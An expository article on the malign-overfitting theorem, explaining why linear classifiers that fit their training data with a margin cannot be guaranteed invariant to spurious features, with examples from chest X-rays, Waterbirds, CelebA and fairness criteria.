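# Classifiers that stop short of fitting their training data in order to be provably invariant

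## Interpolation, invariance and the two-environment model

A classifier is a rule that assigns a label to an input, such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia" to a chest X-ray, or "waterbird" or "landbird" to a photograph. A learning algorithm picks the rule by fitting it to labelled examples, the training data. Modern neural networks have so many adjustable parameters that they can get every training example right, and a classifier that does so is said to interpolate. Interpolation often does no harm on new data of the same kind, but it can when the data come from somewhere else, because some of the features that predict the label in the training data may not predict it there. Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022), in *Malign Overfitting*, proved that a simple statistical model has instances in which every learning algorithm that gets all its training data right by some margin relies on such features,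 while an algorithm that gives up the perfect fit can avoid them.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images, and a separate network could identify the source hospital of more than 99.9% of them. Recognising the hospital was therefore a good way to predict pneumonia. Ranking the images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. (The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen sick patient ranks above a randomly chosen healthy one; guessing gives 0.5.) A network trained on images from both hospitals reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those hospitals and 0.815 on images from a third site, in Indiana.

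That drop came from losing the advantage of telling the two hospitals apart. On Mount Sinai images alone the same network scored 0.805, and on NIH images alone 0.733, so it detected pneumonia no worse in Indiana than at either hospital it was trained on. Zech and colleagues tested this with training sets of 10,000 patients from each hospital and a fixed overall rate of pneumonia. Performance carried over to Indiana when the two hospitals had equal rates. A tenfold difference in rates raised performance on the original hospitals, but the gain did not carry over.

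More recent networks show a different weakness, which lies in their cut-offs. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks on NIH images only and tested them on images from Stanford and Hanoi. The networks mostly kept their ability to rank patients. One network's average AUC fell from 0.857 to 0.824 at Stanford, over eight findings, and rose in Hanoi, over ten. But the cut-offs chosen at NIH no longer worked. The share of edema (fluid in the lungs) cases that this network flagged fell from 0.424 at NIH to 0.008 at Stanford. The theory below is about errors in yes-or-no decisions, so a good ranking alone would not satisfy it.

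An environment is one source of data, such as a hospital or a demographic group. A core feature has the same relation to the label in every environment, as signs of disease in the lung should. A spurious feature's relation to the label changes between environments. An invariant classifier's output does not depend on the spurious feature.

### Waterbirds and CelebA

Much of the experimental work uses two image datasets in which the spurious feature is plain to see. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made the first, Waterbirds, by combining photographs of birds with separate photographs of land and water. The label is the type of bird and the spurious feature is the background. The second, CelebA, consists of celebrity faces; the label is hair colour (blond or not) and the spurious feature is gender. Label and spurious feature together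 split each dataset into four groups, whose sizes *Mind the GAP* (2024) lists:

| Dataset | Group | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbird on land | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds | Landbird on water | 184 | 466 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on land | 56 | 133 | 642 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 133 | 642 |
| CelebA | Non-blond woman | 71,629 | 8,535 | 9,767 |
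| CelebA | Non-blond man | 66,874 | 8,276 | 7,535 |
| CelebA | Blond woman | 22,880 | 2,874 | 2,480 |
| CelebA | Blond man | 1,387 | 182 | 180 |

A rule that used only the background would be right on 95% of the Waterbirds training images and exactly half of the test images. The correlation in CelebA is more lopsided, since gender predicts whether someone is blond much better for men than for women. Only 2% of the men in the training data are blond, compared with about a quarter of the women.

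The usual measure on these datasets is worst-group error, the highest error rate over the four groups. Sagawa and colleagues trained standard networks until they fitted nearly every training image, including those in the smallest groups. When the test groups were mixed in the same proportions as in training, the Waterbirds network had 97.3% accuracy overall but only 60.0% on its worst group. For CelebA the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%, which is below chance.

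Larger networks can make more errors on small groups, even when those groups get extra weight in training, a common remedy. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) used this weighting and varied the width of a network trained on CelebA. The narrowest network could not fit all its training data. It misclassified 12.4% of its worst training group and had a worst-group test error of 25.6%. Networks wide enough to reach zero training error had worst-group test errors above 60%, even though their average error was lower.

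### Why a perfect fit came to seem harmless

Statisticians long treated a perfect fit to the training data as a warning. A model flexible enough to reproduce every training label has presumably overfit, meaning it has learned the noise along with the pattern. Statisticians usually advised using a simpler model, even if it fit the training data less closely.

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) challenged this view in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They trained a network with about 1.6 million parameters on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. It classified 100% of the training images and up to 89% of the test images correctly. They then replaced every training label with a random one and trained the network again with the same settings. It still reached 100% on the training data, but only 9.78% on the test data, which is about chance. The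 network could therefore memorise random labels, yet it generalised when the labels were real. Weight decay, a penalty on large parameters commonly used to reduce overfitting, made little difference. Without image augmentation, test accuracy was 86.03% with the penalty and 85.75% without it.

A model with enough free parameters to fit its training data perfectly is overparameterised. In the linear models below, this means more dimensions $d$ than training examples $N$. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) reviews what followed the random-label experiment, including the "double descent" curve. As a model grows, its test error falls and then rises, as textbooks predict, until the model is just large enough to fit all its training data. Beyond that size the error falls again, sometimes below its earlier minimum.

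The term "benign overfitting" comes from *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (2019) and describes a model that fits noisy labels perfectly yet predicts about as well as the best possible model. In that paper, this typically happens when the inputs have very many dimensions whose variances fall off slowly. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) extends the theory to other ways of choosing among the perfect fits, and finds that the results can differ sharply between Gaussian and non-Gaussian data. The popular explanation is that learning algorithms have a built-in bias towards simple models, but Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that it still lacks a theorem connecting an individual model's simplicity to its accuracy on new data.

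For classification, the result closest to the model of Wald and colleagues is a theorem by Chatterji and Long (2020), in *Finite-sample Analysis of Interpolating Linear Classifiers in the Overparameterized Regime*. In its simplest case, a fair coin picks the label, +1 or −1, and the input comes from a Gaussian cloud in $p$ dimensions, centred at $\mu$ for one label and at $-\mu$ for the other. An adversary may then corrupt a small fraction $\eta$ of the labels. The learner returns the maximum-margin classifier: of all the hyperplanes that separate the training data, the one whose nearest training point is farthest away. (Gradient descent on the usual logistic loss, with no penalty added, converges to this same direction.) With high probability its error on new data is at most

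$$\eta + \exp\left(-c\,\frac{\|\mu\|^4}{p}\right),$$

where $c$ is a positive constant. If labels flip at random at rate $\eta$, no classifier can do better than $\eta$, so the second term bounds the whole cost of having fitted the noise. It vanishes as $p$ grows, provided that $\|\mu\|$ grows faster than $p^{1/4}$. The theorem also needs $p$ to exceed roughly the square of the number of examples.

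This is because, in so many dimensions, each training point has a large random component that it shares with almost no other point. The classifier can use that component to fit a mislabelled point's label with little effect on its prediction for a new input, whose random component points in a different direction. However, accuracy degrades when there are too many irrelevant dimensions and the signal is fixed.

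All of this assumes that new inputs come from the same distribution as the training data. Wald and colleagues keep the two Gaussian clouds but drop that assumption.

### A model with one core and one spurious direction

Their model has two fixed vectors in $d$-dimensional space, at right angles to each other. The core direction $\mu_c$ has length $r_c$, and the spurious direction $\mu_s$ has length $r_s$. An environment is fixed by one number $\theta$ between −1 and 1. In each environment the label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and given the label the input follows

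$$x \mid y \;\sim\; \mathcal{N}\big(y(\mu_c + \theta\mu_s),\; \sigma^2 I\big).$$

The input is the sum of a core term $y\mu_c$, a spurious term $y\theta\mu_s$, and independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in every coordinate. The core term always agrees with the label. The spurious term agrees with it when $\theta = 1$, carries no information about it when $\theta = 0$, and disagrees with it when $\theta = -1$.

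The learner receives $N_1$ examples from an environment with $\theta = \theta_1$ and $N_2$ from an otherwise identical environment with $\theta = \theta_2$. It may use the environment labels during training, but the classifier it returns may not depend on them, because it may be applied in a new environment, such as a hospital that was not in the training data. The classifier is a vector $w$, and its prediction for an input $x$ is the sign of $w\cdot x$.

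The model matches the X-ray case only loosely. Pneumonia was far more common at one of Zech and colleagues' hospitals than at the other, whereas in the model both labels are equally common in both environments and only the link between the spurious feature and the label changes. A closer medical example would be a mark that accompanies disease within one hospital but not within another, such as the traces of a particular ward or scanner.

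### Error in one environment and in the worst one

The error rate of a given $w$ follows in three lines. The classifier errs when $y\,(w\cdot x)$ is negative. Multiplying the input by its label cancels the label in the signal, because $y^2 = 1$, and leaves

$$y\,(w\cdot x) = w\cdot\mu_c + \theta\, w\cdot\mu_s + \text{noise},$$

where the noise is Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma\|w\|$. The probability that the sum falls below zero is therefore

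$$\epsilon_\theta(w) = Q\left(\frac{w\cdot\mu_c + \theta\, w\cdot\mu_s}{\sigma\|w\|}\right),$$

where $Q(t)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds $t$. $Q$ decreases in $t$, and $Q(0) = 1/2$.

Robust error is the highest value of $\epsilon_\theta(w)$ over all $\theta$ from −1 to 1, including values absent from the training data. The numerator is linear in $\theta$, so the worst case is at $\theta = -1$ or $\theta = 1$, where the numerator equals $w\cdot\mu_c - |w\cdot\mu_s|$. Any dependence on the spurious direction, positive or negative, reduces this value. If $w\cdot\mu_s$ is at least as large as $w\cdot\mu_c$, the numerator is zero or negative at $\theta = -1$, and the robust error is at least 1/2, no better than chance.

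Some numbers make the trade visible. Hold the core term $w\cdot\mu_c/(\sigma\|w\|)$ at 2 and vary the spurious term $w\cdot\mu_s/(\sigma\|w\|)$:

| Spurious term | Error at θ = 1 | Error at θ = 0 | Error at θ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 1 | 0.13% | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| 2 | 0.003% | 2.3% | 50% |
| 3 | 0.00003% | 2.3% | 84.1% |

An observer with data only from $\theta = 1$ would prefer the last row.

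Ordinary training goes wrong here even without overfitting. In one of their simulations, Wald and colleagues set $r_c = 1$ and $r_s = 2$, with 800 examples at $\theta = 1$ and 100 at $\theta = 0$. A learner that ignores the environments and averages $yx$ over the pooled data gets, noise aside, $w = \mu_c + \tfrac{8}{9}\mu_s$, for which $w\cdot\mu_c = 1$ and $w\cdot\mu_s \approx 3.6$. That is far past the threshold, and more data in the same proportions would not change it. To do better, a learner has to compare the two environments.

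### One condition behind several criteria

Researchers have proposed many ways to make that comparison, some for robustness and some for fairness. Wald and colleagues show that nearly all of them reduce to the same equation in this model. Let $m_e = w\cdot\mu_c + \theta_e\, w\cdot\mu_s$ be the average score $w\cdot x$ of the positive examples in environment $e$. The negative examples average $-m_e$, and the scores have the same spread in both classes and both environments. We assume unlimited data and $\theta_1 \neq \theta_2$.

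- **Equalized Odds and conditional feature matching** require the scores to have the same distribution in both environments among examples with the same label. The spreads already agree, so this means $m_1 = m_2$. Equal Opportunity, which asks that true positives be treated alike in each group, imposes the condition on the positives only and gives the same equation.
- **Calibration across environments** requires a given score to imply the same probability of a positive label in both. In environment $e$, the log-odds of a positive label at score $\alpha$ are $2m_e\alpha/(\sigma^2\|w\|^2)$. These agree for every $\alpha$ only if $m_1 = m_2$.
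- **Equal risks** require the same error in both environments. By the error formula, that again means $m_1 = m_2$.

If $m_1 = m_2$, then $(\theta_1 - \theta_2)\, w\cdot\mu_s = 0$, so $w\cdot\mu_s = 0$ and the classifier is orthogonal to the spurious direction. Wald and colleagues add another criterion, that the scores, pooled over labels, have the same distribution in both environments. This criterion also admits the undesirable solution $m_1 = -m_2$, a classifier that is wrong in one environment exactly as often as it is right in the other.

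This agreement depends on the model's simplifying assumptions. In *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) study what happens when the label is more common in one group than in another. They distinguish marginal invariance, where a model's internal representation has the same distribution in every group, from class-conditional invariance, where the distributions need to match only among people with the same label. Marginal invariance implies demographic parity (equal rates of positive predictions), and class-conditional invariance implies Equalized Odds. When label and group are dependent, an informative but imperfect predictor cannot satisfy both criteria, and neither is compatible with calibration within each group.

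The conflict appears in the measurements on Adult, a standard benchmark for predicting income. Ordinary training left a gap of 0.40 in demographic parity and 0.28 in Equalized Odds. Enforcing marginal invariance cut the parity gap to 0.04 but raised the Equalized Odds gap to 0.40. Enforcing class-conditional invariance instead cut the Equalized Odds gap to 0.08 and left a parity gap of 0.17. Both interventions worsened calibration between the groups.

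If a classifier satisfies demographic parity, its error rates in two groups must also sum to at least the difference in how common the label is in each group. In Zech and colleagues' two hospitals, where pneumonia rates were 34.2% and 1.2%, these error rates would have to sum to at least 33 percentage points. In the Gaussian model, both labels have probability one half in every environment, so the bound is zero and the conflict does not arise. A proof about $w\cdot\mu_s$ therefore covers all these criteria within the model, but anyone working with real hospitals or borrowers has to choose among them.

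### The normalised margin

It remains to say what counts as fitting the training data. The obvious definition is zero training error, and Wald and colleagues give a reason for not using it. Anyone can turn a classifier into an interpolating one by adding a special case for each training point that it gets wrong. With no limit on the kind of classifier, an invariant rule with a short list of exceptions would then count as both invariant and interpolating, and its behaviour on new inputs would be untouched. To exclude such constructions they ask for a little room around every point. A classifier $w$ separates the training data with normalised margin $\gamma > 0$ if every training example satisfies

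$$\frac{y\,(w\cdot x)}{\|w\|} > \gamma\sqrt{\sigma^2 d}.$$

The left side is the distance from the example to the decision boundary, with a positive sign when the example is on the correct side. The factor $\sqrt{\sigma^2 d}$ is roughly the length of a typical input, since the noise has variance $\sigma^2$ in each of $d$ coordinates. Dividing by it keeps margins comparable as $d$ grows.

To see what size of margin is normal, suppose $\sigma^2 = 1/d$, so that inputs have length about 1, and the signals $r_c$ and $r_s$ are small compared with $1/\sqrt{N}$. A simple classifier is the average of $yx$ over all $N$ training examples. The noise vectors of different examples are nearly orthogonal, so this average has length about $1/\sqrt{N}$. Its inner product with any one $yx$ from the training set is about $1/N$, nearly all of it from that example's own noise. Dividing the inner product by the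 length gives a margin of about $1/\sqrt{N}$. Wald and colleagues prove that for suitable parameters the margin exceeds $1/(4\sqrt{N})$ with probability at least 99%, so even this crude classifier interpolates, mostly by memorising the noise in each example.

The invariant classifier $w = \mu_c$ can separate the data too. In every environment, the distance of each training point from the classifier's boundary is Gaussian with mean $r_c$ and variance $1/d$, because the spurious part does not affect it. When $d$ is large enough, all $N$ distances are close to $r_c$, and so is the normalised margin. The model therefore has an invariant interpolating classifier, and the impossibility theorem concerns whether a learning algorithm can find it from the two samples.

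## Why a learner that separates its training data cannot be guaranteed invariant

In the Gaussian model a learner can achieve invariance, and a learner can separate its training data with a margin, but no learner can reliably do both. Wald and colleagues state this as a theorem about two samples. Fix the sample sizes $N_1$ and $N_2$, both above 65, and write $N$ for their sum. Fix a margin $\gamma$ of at most $1/(4\sqrt{N})$ and a target error $\epsilon > 0$. In environment 1 the spurious feature always agrees with the label, so $\theta_1 = 1$. In environment 2, $\theta_2$ may take any value below 1 that satisfies

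$$\theta_2 > -\frac{N_1\gamma}{\sqrt{288\,N_2}}.$$

Then there are signal lengths $r_c$ and $r_s$, a dimension $d > N$ and a noise level $\sigma$ for which three statements hold together:

1. **Invariance is attainable.** With probability at least 99%, a two-stage algorithm (the subject of the next section) returns a classifier with robust error below $\epsilon$.
2. **Interpolation is attainable.** With probability at least 99%, the plain average of $yx$ over the training data separates that data with normalised margin $\gamma$.
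3. **Interpolation precludes invariance.** Let $\mu_c$ point in a uniformly random direction, and $\mu_s$ in a uniformly random direction at right angles to it. If a learner's classifier separates the data with normalised margin $\gamma$, then with probability at least 99% its robust error is at least 1/2.

The learner can be any rule that maps the two samples to a vector $w$, regardless of computing time. The third statement therefore applies to ordinary training, every invariance penalty and any future method, as long as the resulting classifier is linear and keeps the margin. Earlier theory, such as that of Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, dealt specifically with the maximum-margin classifier.

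### The conditions for the negative part

Proposition 1 in the paper gives the third statement with explicit conditions. With $\sigma^2 = 1/d$ as before, Wald and colleagues require

$$N\max(r_c^2, r_s^2) \le c_r, \qquad r_s^2/r_c^2 \ge (1 + h)\,C_r, \qquad d\,(N_1\gamma r_c)^2 \ge C_d\,N\log(1/\delta),$$

where $h$ stands for $\sqrt{N_2}/(N_1\gamma)$.

Here $\delta$ is the permitted probability of failure. The proof requires $c_r \le 1/64$, $C_r \ge 32$ and $C_d \ge 11{,}520$.

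The bound on the lengths makes both signals very small compared with the noise. With 900 training examples, neither can be longer than about 0.004. The bound on the ratio makes the spurious signal stronger than the core one, and the bound on $d$ makes chance overlaps between unrelated vectors negligible.

Someone who knew the core direction could classify accurately even though the core signal is so short, because the noise spreads over all $d$ dimensions and has a standard deviation of only $1/\sqrt{d}$ along any single direction. The classifier $w = \mu_c$ therefore errs with probability $Q(r_c\sqrt{d})$, which goes to zero as $d$ grows.

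### Directions outside the training data

The $N$ training inputs span a subspace of at most $N$ dimensions, far fewer than $d$. The proof starts by splitting the classifier into a part inside that subspace and a part $w_\perp$ orthogonal to it.

Suppose the whole space is rotated in a way that leaves the training inputs where they are. The noise has no preferred direction and the directions of $\mu_c$ and $\mu_s$ are random, so the rotated pair of signals is exactly as likely, given the data, as the original. The sample therefore contains no information about which way $\mu_s$ points outside the span. Whatever $w_\perp$ the learner picks, its inner product with $\mu_s$ has a typical size of at most $r_s\|w_\perp\|/\sqrt{d-N}$, which is negligible for large $d$. The same holds for $\mu_c$.

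The component $w_\perp$ also doesn't help with the margin. It is orthogonal to every training input, so it makes $w$ longer without changing any training score. A learner trained for a large margin can therefore drop it.

This step depends on the random directions. If $\mu_c$ were one fixed, known vector, a "learner" could ignore the data and return it.

### A classifier as a weighted sum of examples

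Inside the span, the classifier is a weighted sum of the training examples,

$$w = \sum_i \beta_i\, y_i x_i, \qquad\text{where}\quad y_i x_i = \mu_c + \theta_i\mu_s + n_i$$

and $n_i$ is the noise in example $i$. Let $B_1$ be the sum of the weights in environment 1 and $B_2$ the sum in environment 2. Every example contributes one copy of $\mu_c$, and each example in environment 2 contributes only $\theta_2$ copies of $\mu_s$, so

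$$w\cdot\mu_c \approx r_c^2\,(B_1 + B_2), \qquad w\cdot\mu_s \approx r_s^2\,(B_1 + \theta_2 B_2).$$

The approximation ignores chance overlaps between the noise and the signals. For a classifier of length 1, these overlaps add at most about $r_c\sqrt{N/d}$ to the core term, even with the worst possible weights. The condition on $d$ makes this small compared with $r_c^2 N_1\gamma$, which is the relevant scale in what follows.

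The classifier is invariant only if $B_1 + \theta_2 B_2$ is close to zero. In the simplest case, $\theta_2 = 0$, so $B_1$ must be close to zero.

### What a margin costs

A margin does not permit this. Take $\theta_2 = 0$ and scale $w$ to length 1. The noise vectors have length about 1 and are nearly orthogonal, so example $i$ in environment 1 has the score

$$y_i\,(w\cdot x_i) \approx \beta_i + r_c^2(B_1 + B_2) + r_s^2 B_1,$$

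and the margin requires this to exceed $\gamma$. The first term comes from the example's own noise, and the other two come from the signals. Because the signals are so short, nearly all of the score has to come from $\beta_i$. In other words, the classifier has to memorise the example.

Wald and colleagues use Lagrange duality, a standard tool for minimisation under constraints, to bound how small $B_1$ can be for a classifier of length 1 that meets every margin constraint. They multiply each constraint by a non-negative number, called its multiplier, and add the results. Any choice of multipliers gives a lower bound on the minimum, so the proof only has to exhibit one choice that makes the bound large enough.

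With $\theta_2 = 0$ and the chance overlaps set aside, a simple choice is enough: the same multiplier for every example in environment 1, zero for every example in environment 2, and one more for the length of $w$. Adding the $N_1$ margin constraints gives

$$\big(1 + N_1 r_c^2 + N_1 r_s^2\big)B_1 + N_1 r_c^2 B_2 \ge N_1\gamma.$$

The length constraint limits $B_2$. Since $\|w\| = 1$, the squares of the weights sum to at most about 1, and $N_2$ numbers whose squares sum to at most 1 cannot add up to more than $\sqrt{N_2}$. Therefore

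$$B_1 \ge \frac{N_1\big(\gamma - r_c^2\sqrt{N_2}\big)}{1 + N_1(r_c^2 + r_s^2)}.$$

Under the conditions of Proposition 1, $r_c^2\sqrt{N_2}$ is less than $\gamma/2000$ and $N_1(r_c^2 + r_s^2)$ is less than 1/32. So $B_1$ is at least $0.96\,N_1\gamma$, which means that the $N_1$ examples in environment 1 need an average weight of almost $\gamma$.

### The spurious part outgrows the core part

Each unit of weight spent on memorising an example in environment 1 brings a copy of $\mu_s$ along with it. If $w\cdot\mu_c$ is zero or negative, the robust error is at least 1/2 already. Otherwise,

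$$\frac{w\cdot\mu_s}{w\cdot\mu_c} \;\ge\; \frac{r_s^2}{r_c^2}\cdot\frac{B_1}{B_1 + \sqrt{N_2}} \;\ge\; \frac{r_s^2}{r_c^2}\Big/\left(1 + 1.05\,\frac{\sqrt{N_2}}{N_1\gamma}\right).$$

The bracket is almost the same as the one in Proposition 1's condition on $r_s^2/r_c^2$, which is where that condition comes from. With $C_r = 32$, the spurious component is at least thirty times the core component. If the two were equal, the robust error would already be 1/2, so the factor of thirty leaves room for the chance overlaps and for nonzero values of $\theta_2$.

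The term $\sqrt{N_2}/(N_1\gamma)$ measures how much environment 2 can help. Its examples carry the core signal without the spurious one, so it would help to weight them heavily. But a classifier of length 1 can place a total weight of at most $\sqrt{N_2}$ on them, while the margin requires a total of about $N_1\gamma$ on environment 1. Environment 2 therefore helps less when it is small or the margin is large.

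### When the second environment reverses the correlation

The theorem puts a lower limit on $\theta_2$ because the spurious component can cancel out when $\theta_2$ is strongly negative. The spurious feature then tends to disagree with the label in environment 2, so positive weights in the two environments pull the spurious component in opposite directions. A learner can memorise every example and still have a total, $B_1 + \theta_2 B_2$, of zero.

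If environment 1 has 800 examples with $\theta_1 = 1$ and environment 2 has 100 with $\theta_2 = -1$, giving each example in environment 2 eight times the weight of one in environment 1 cancels the spurious terms exactly. Scaled to length 1, the resulting classifier has weights of about 0.012 in environment 1 and 0.094 in environment 2. Both exceed $1/(4\sqrt{900}) \approx 0.0083$, the largest margin the theorem considers for 900 examples, so the classifier is invariant and comfortably interpolates the training data. A learner could find it, since it can estimate $\theta_2$ well enough from the data when $d$ is large.

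Reweighting the smaller environment, an old remedy, works perfectly here. It fails when that environment's data merely lack the spurious correlation, because memorising them then produces nothing to offset the copies of $\mu_s$ from environment 1.

### Separating the data is the easy part

The theorem's second statement rests on Proposition 3, which makes precise the earlier estimate that $\bar{w}$, the average of $yx$ over the training data, has a margin of about $1/\sqrt{N}$. With the signals included, example $i$ has a score of about

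$$\frac{1}{N} + r_c^2 + \theta_i\bar\theta\, r_s^2,$$

where $\bar\theta$ is the average of $\theta$ over the training examples. The length of $\bar{w}$ is about $\sqrt{1/N + r_c^2 + \bar\theta^2 r_s^2}$. If both squared lengths are at most $1/(64N)$, dividing the score by the length gives a margin of at least $0.96/\sqrt{N}$, comfortably above the required $1/(4\sqrt{N})$.

As printed, Proposition 3 has a stricter condition, requiring the lengths themselves, not their squares, to be at most a constant over $N$. This conflicts with the rest of the argument, because Wald and colleagues set $r_s^2 = c/N$ when they assemble the theorem. For $N = 900$ and $c = 1/64$, this makes $r_s$ about 0.004, but the printed condition would limit it to about 0.00002. The mismatch looks like a mistake in the proposition's statement. The theorem still holds, because the proof of Proposition 3, like the calculation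 above, uses only signal lengths of order $1/\sqrt{N}$.

### The conditions in numbers

The figures below use the sample sizes from the previous section's simulation, with 800 examples in environment 1 and 100 in environment 2. They are calculated from the paper's formulas, and Wald and colleagues do not report them. The calculations use a failure probability of 1% and the largest permitted margin, $\gamma = 1/(4\sqrt{900}) \approx 0.0083$, which is the most favourable choice for the theorem. The last column repeats the calculation for an idealised case with very short signals and no chance overlaps, where the slack in the constants is unnecessary.

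| Quantity | With the proof's constants | Idealised case |
|---|---|---|
| Values of $\theta_2$ covered | above −0.04 | above about −0.7 |
| Required $r_s^2/r_c^2$, at $\theta_2 = 0$ | 80 | 2.5 |
| Size of $N_2$ at which every $\theta_2$ is covered | below about $N_1/4600$ | below $N_1/16$ |
| Required dimension $d$ | about 5 trillion | none (overlaps ignored) |

Taken literally, the proof covers second environments in which the spurious correlation is absent or positive, but almost none in which it is reversed. Environment 1 would need more than 300,000 examples for the proof to cover every value of $\theta_2$ when environment 2 has the minimum of 66.

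The theorem is an existence result, so it needs only one setting of the parameters in which interpolating learners fail and another learner succeeds. Its explicit constants describe no practical problem, since no one will train a linear classifier on five trillion features, but they come from generous bounds on the overlaps. The idealised column suggests that the same mechanism operates at much milder values. In the simulation, $r_s = 2$ and $r_c = 1$, a squared ratio of 4, and Wald and colleagues still found that learners lost their robustness as the dimension grew and they began to interpolate. The evidence that this happens at moderate dimensions is therefore experimental, and the proof gives a reason to expect it.

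### Invariant separators that no learner can find

The classifier $w = \mu_c$ from the end of the previous section is invariant and separates the data, with a margin of about $r_c$. With the proof's constants and the sample sizes above, that is roughly 0.0005, below the required 0.0083. The theorem might hold simply because no invariant classifier has a large enough margin.

Invariant separators with a good margin do exist, as Wald and colleagues show in an appendix, so a lack of them is not the reason. Subtracting the component along $\mu_s$ from the average $\bar{w}$ gives one such classifier, orthogonal to the spurious direction. It keeps almost all of the memorised noise, so each training example still has a score of about $1/N$, and the margin is still about $1/\sqrt{N} \approx 0.033$. With the parameters above, its robust error is practically zero.

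The subtraction requires knowing $\mu_s$. Under the theorem's conditions, no more than about an eighth of the length of $\mu_s$ lies inside the span of the training data, and the sample contains no information about the direction of the rest. A learner could substitute the difference between the averages of $yx$ in environments 1 and 2, but with these sample sizes that difference contains noise of length 0.11 and a spurious signal of length only 0.004. The difference also lies inside the span, so subtracting it only changes the weights $\beta_i$. At $\theta_2 = 0$, the subtraction can remove the spurious component only by driving $B_1$ towards zero, and environment 1 then loses its margin.

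Many of the classifiers that separate the training data are excellent, but the data contains no information that distinguishes them from the bad ones. More computing time or a cleverer penalty would therefore not help as long as the learner has to separate that data with a margin.

*No-Free-Fairness* (June 2026) similarly shows that learning from a finite sample can by itself produce unequal performance across subgroups, even in a noise-free task that has a perfectly fair and accurate solution. Requiring strict relative fairness can exponentially increase the number of examples needed for good performance. These impossibility theorems rule out guarantees that hold for every data distribution, so they don't conflict with the positive half of the malign-overfitting theorem, which guarantees success only within one Gaussian family. The malign-overfitting theorem also identifies the margin requirement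 as a more specific cause of failure, since the same two samples are enough for invariance once the learner drops that requirement.

### How much depends on the margin

Wald and colleagues published the conference version at ICLR 2023 under the subtitle *Interpolation and Invariance Are Fundamentally at Odds*. Its abstract describes the result as covering any interpolating learning rule "with an arbitrarily small margin". This is correct, but one must first fix the margin $\gamma$, however small, and then pick a problem to suit it. The smaller the margin, the stronger the spurious signal must be relative to the core signal. For a problem that is already fixed, the theorem does not cover classifiers whose margin falls below some threshold.

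A simple learner shows that this gap is real. Suppose $\theta_2 = 0$ and the learner averages $yx$ over environment 2 alone. These examples carry no spurious signal, so the average is orthogonal to $\mu_s$ apart from chance overlaps. The resulting classifier gets the environment 2 examples right because it has memorised them. The environment 1 examples are like new data to it, and with the worked case's five trillion dimensions it misclassifies fewer than one in a million of them. With high probability, it therefore fits all 900 training examples and is very nearly invariant.

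This does not contradict the theorem, because the margin in environment 1 is only about 0.000002, nearly 4,000 times smaller than the $\gamma$ for which the problem was built. But it does show that "interpolation" in the title cannot mean zero training error. In this example, invariance conflicts with the requirement that every training point lie at some distance from the boundary.

The margin matters less when the spurious feature still helps in environment 2. Suppose that $\theta_2$ is positive, say 0.5. To cancel the spurious component, $B_1$ would have to be negative, which means memorising environment 1 with the wrong sign. The core signal is too weak to outweigh the memorised noise, so the classifier would get many of those training examples wrong. Ignoring chance overlaps, separating the training data by any margin therefore forces a robust error of at least 1/2, provided that $\theta_2$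 is at least slightly larger than $r_c^2/r_s^2$ (1/80 in the worked case). Two hospitals that share a misleading cue to different degrees are closer to this case than to $\theta_2 = 0$.

Ordinary training also tends to produce margins even when the objective doesn't include them, because gradient descent leads to the maximum-margin classifier if run long enough. A learner would therefore have to be designed to stay within the cases the theorem doesn't cover.

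### Linear classifiers and random directions

A linear classifier must use the same vector to memorise and to predict, so putting weight on a training example also adds a copy of $\mu_s$ to that vector. A nonlinear classifier does not have this constraint.

Any two inputs in the Gaussian model lie about $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ apart because the noise vectors are nearly orthogonal. Consequently, a rule can return each training point's label inside a ball of radius 0.5 around that point and apply the output of an invariant learner everywhere else. This rule fits all the training data, and each training point is at least 0.5 from any input that the rule labels differently, which is sixty times the margin in the worked case. But a new input almost never falls inside a ball, so the rule is as invariant as the learner it uses outside the balls.

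The margin requirement thus prevents linear classifiers, but not nonlinear ones, from using a list of exceptions, so the theorem does not extend to all classifiers that fit every training point with a margin. For neural networks, it describes what may go wrong, and experiments have to confirm it. Some have, including those of Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, whose wide networks fit the CelebA training data perfectly but did badly on the worst test group. Training therefore did not lead these networks to anything like the rule with balls around training points.

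The theorem applies more directly to methods that keep a network's features fixed and fit a linear classifier on top, but its conditions can fail there too. ResNet-50, a common image network, has 2,048 features in its last layer. Waterbirds has 4,795 training images, so a linear classifier on those features is not overparameterised.

Real features do not point in random directions, but the average over random directions still rules out a guarantee that covers every direction. If an interpolating learner fails with probability 99% on average over all directions, it must fail at least that often for some particular directions. But a learner may have prior information about the directions. A network that has already seen millions of photographs may represent the shape of a bird more prominently than the background, and a doctor may know that a scanner's label in the corner of an X-ray is irrelevant.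 The rotation argument fails for such a learner, because rotated signals are no longer equally likely. Combining a perfect fit with invariance in a linear model requires prior knowledge of this kind, or a second environment that reverses the correlation.

### Robustness of another kind needs more parameters

*The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, March 2026) proves a theorem that seems at first to suggest the opposite. It concerns a classifier's stability, defined as the average distance from an input to the decision boundary. A classifier that fits its $n$ training examples with only about $n$ parameters must be unstable. Fitting them closely with high stability takes on the order of $nd$ parameters, where $d$ is the dimension of the input. In experiments on the image datasets MNIST and CIFAR-10, stability rose with the width of the network.

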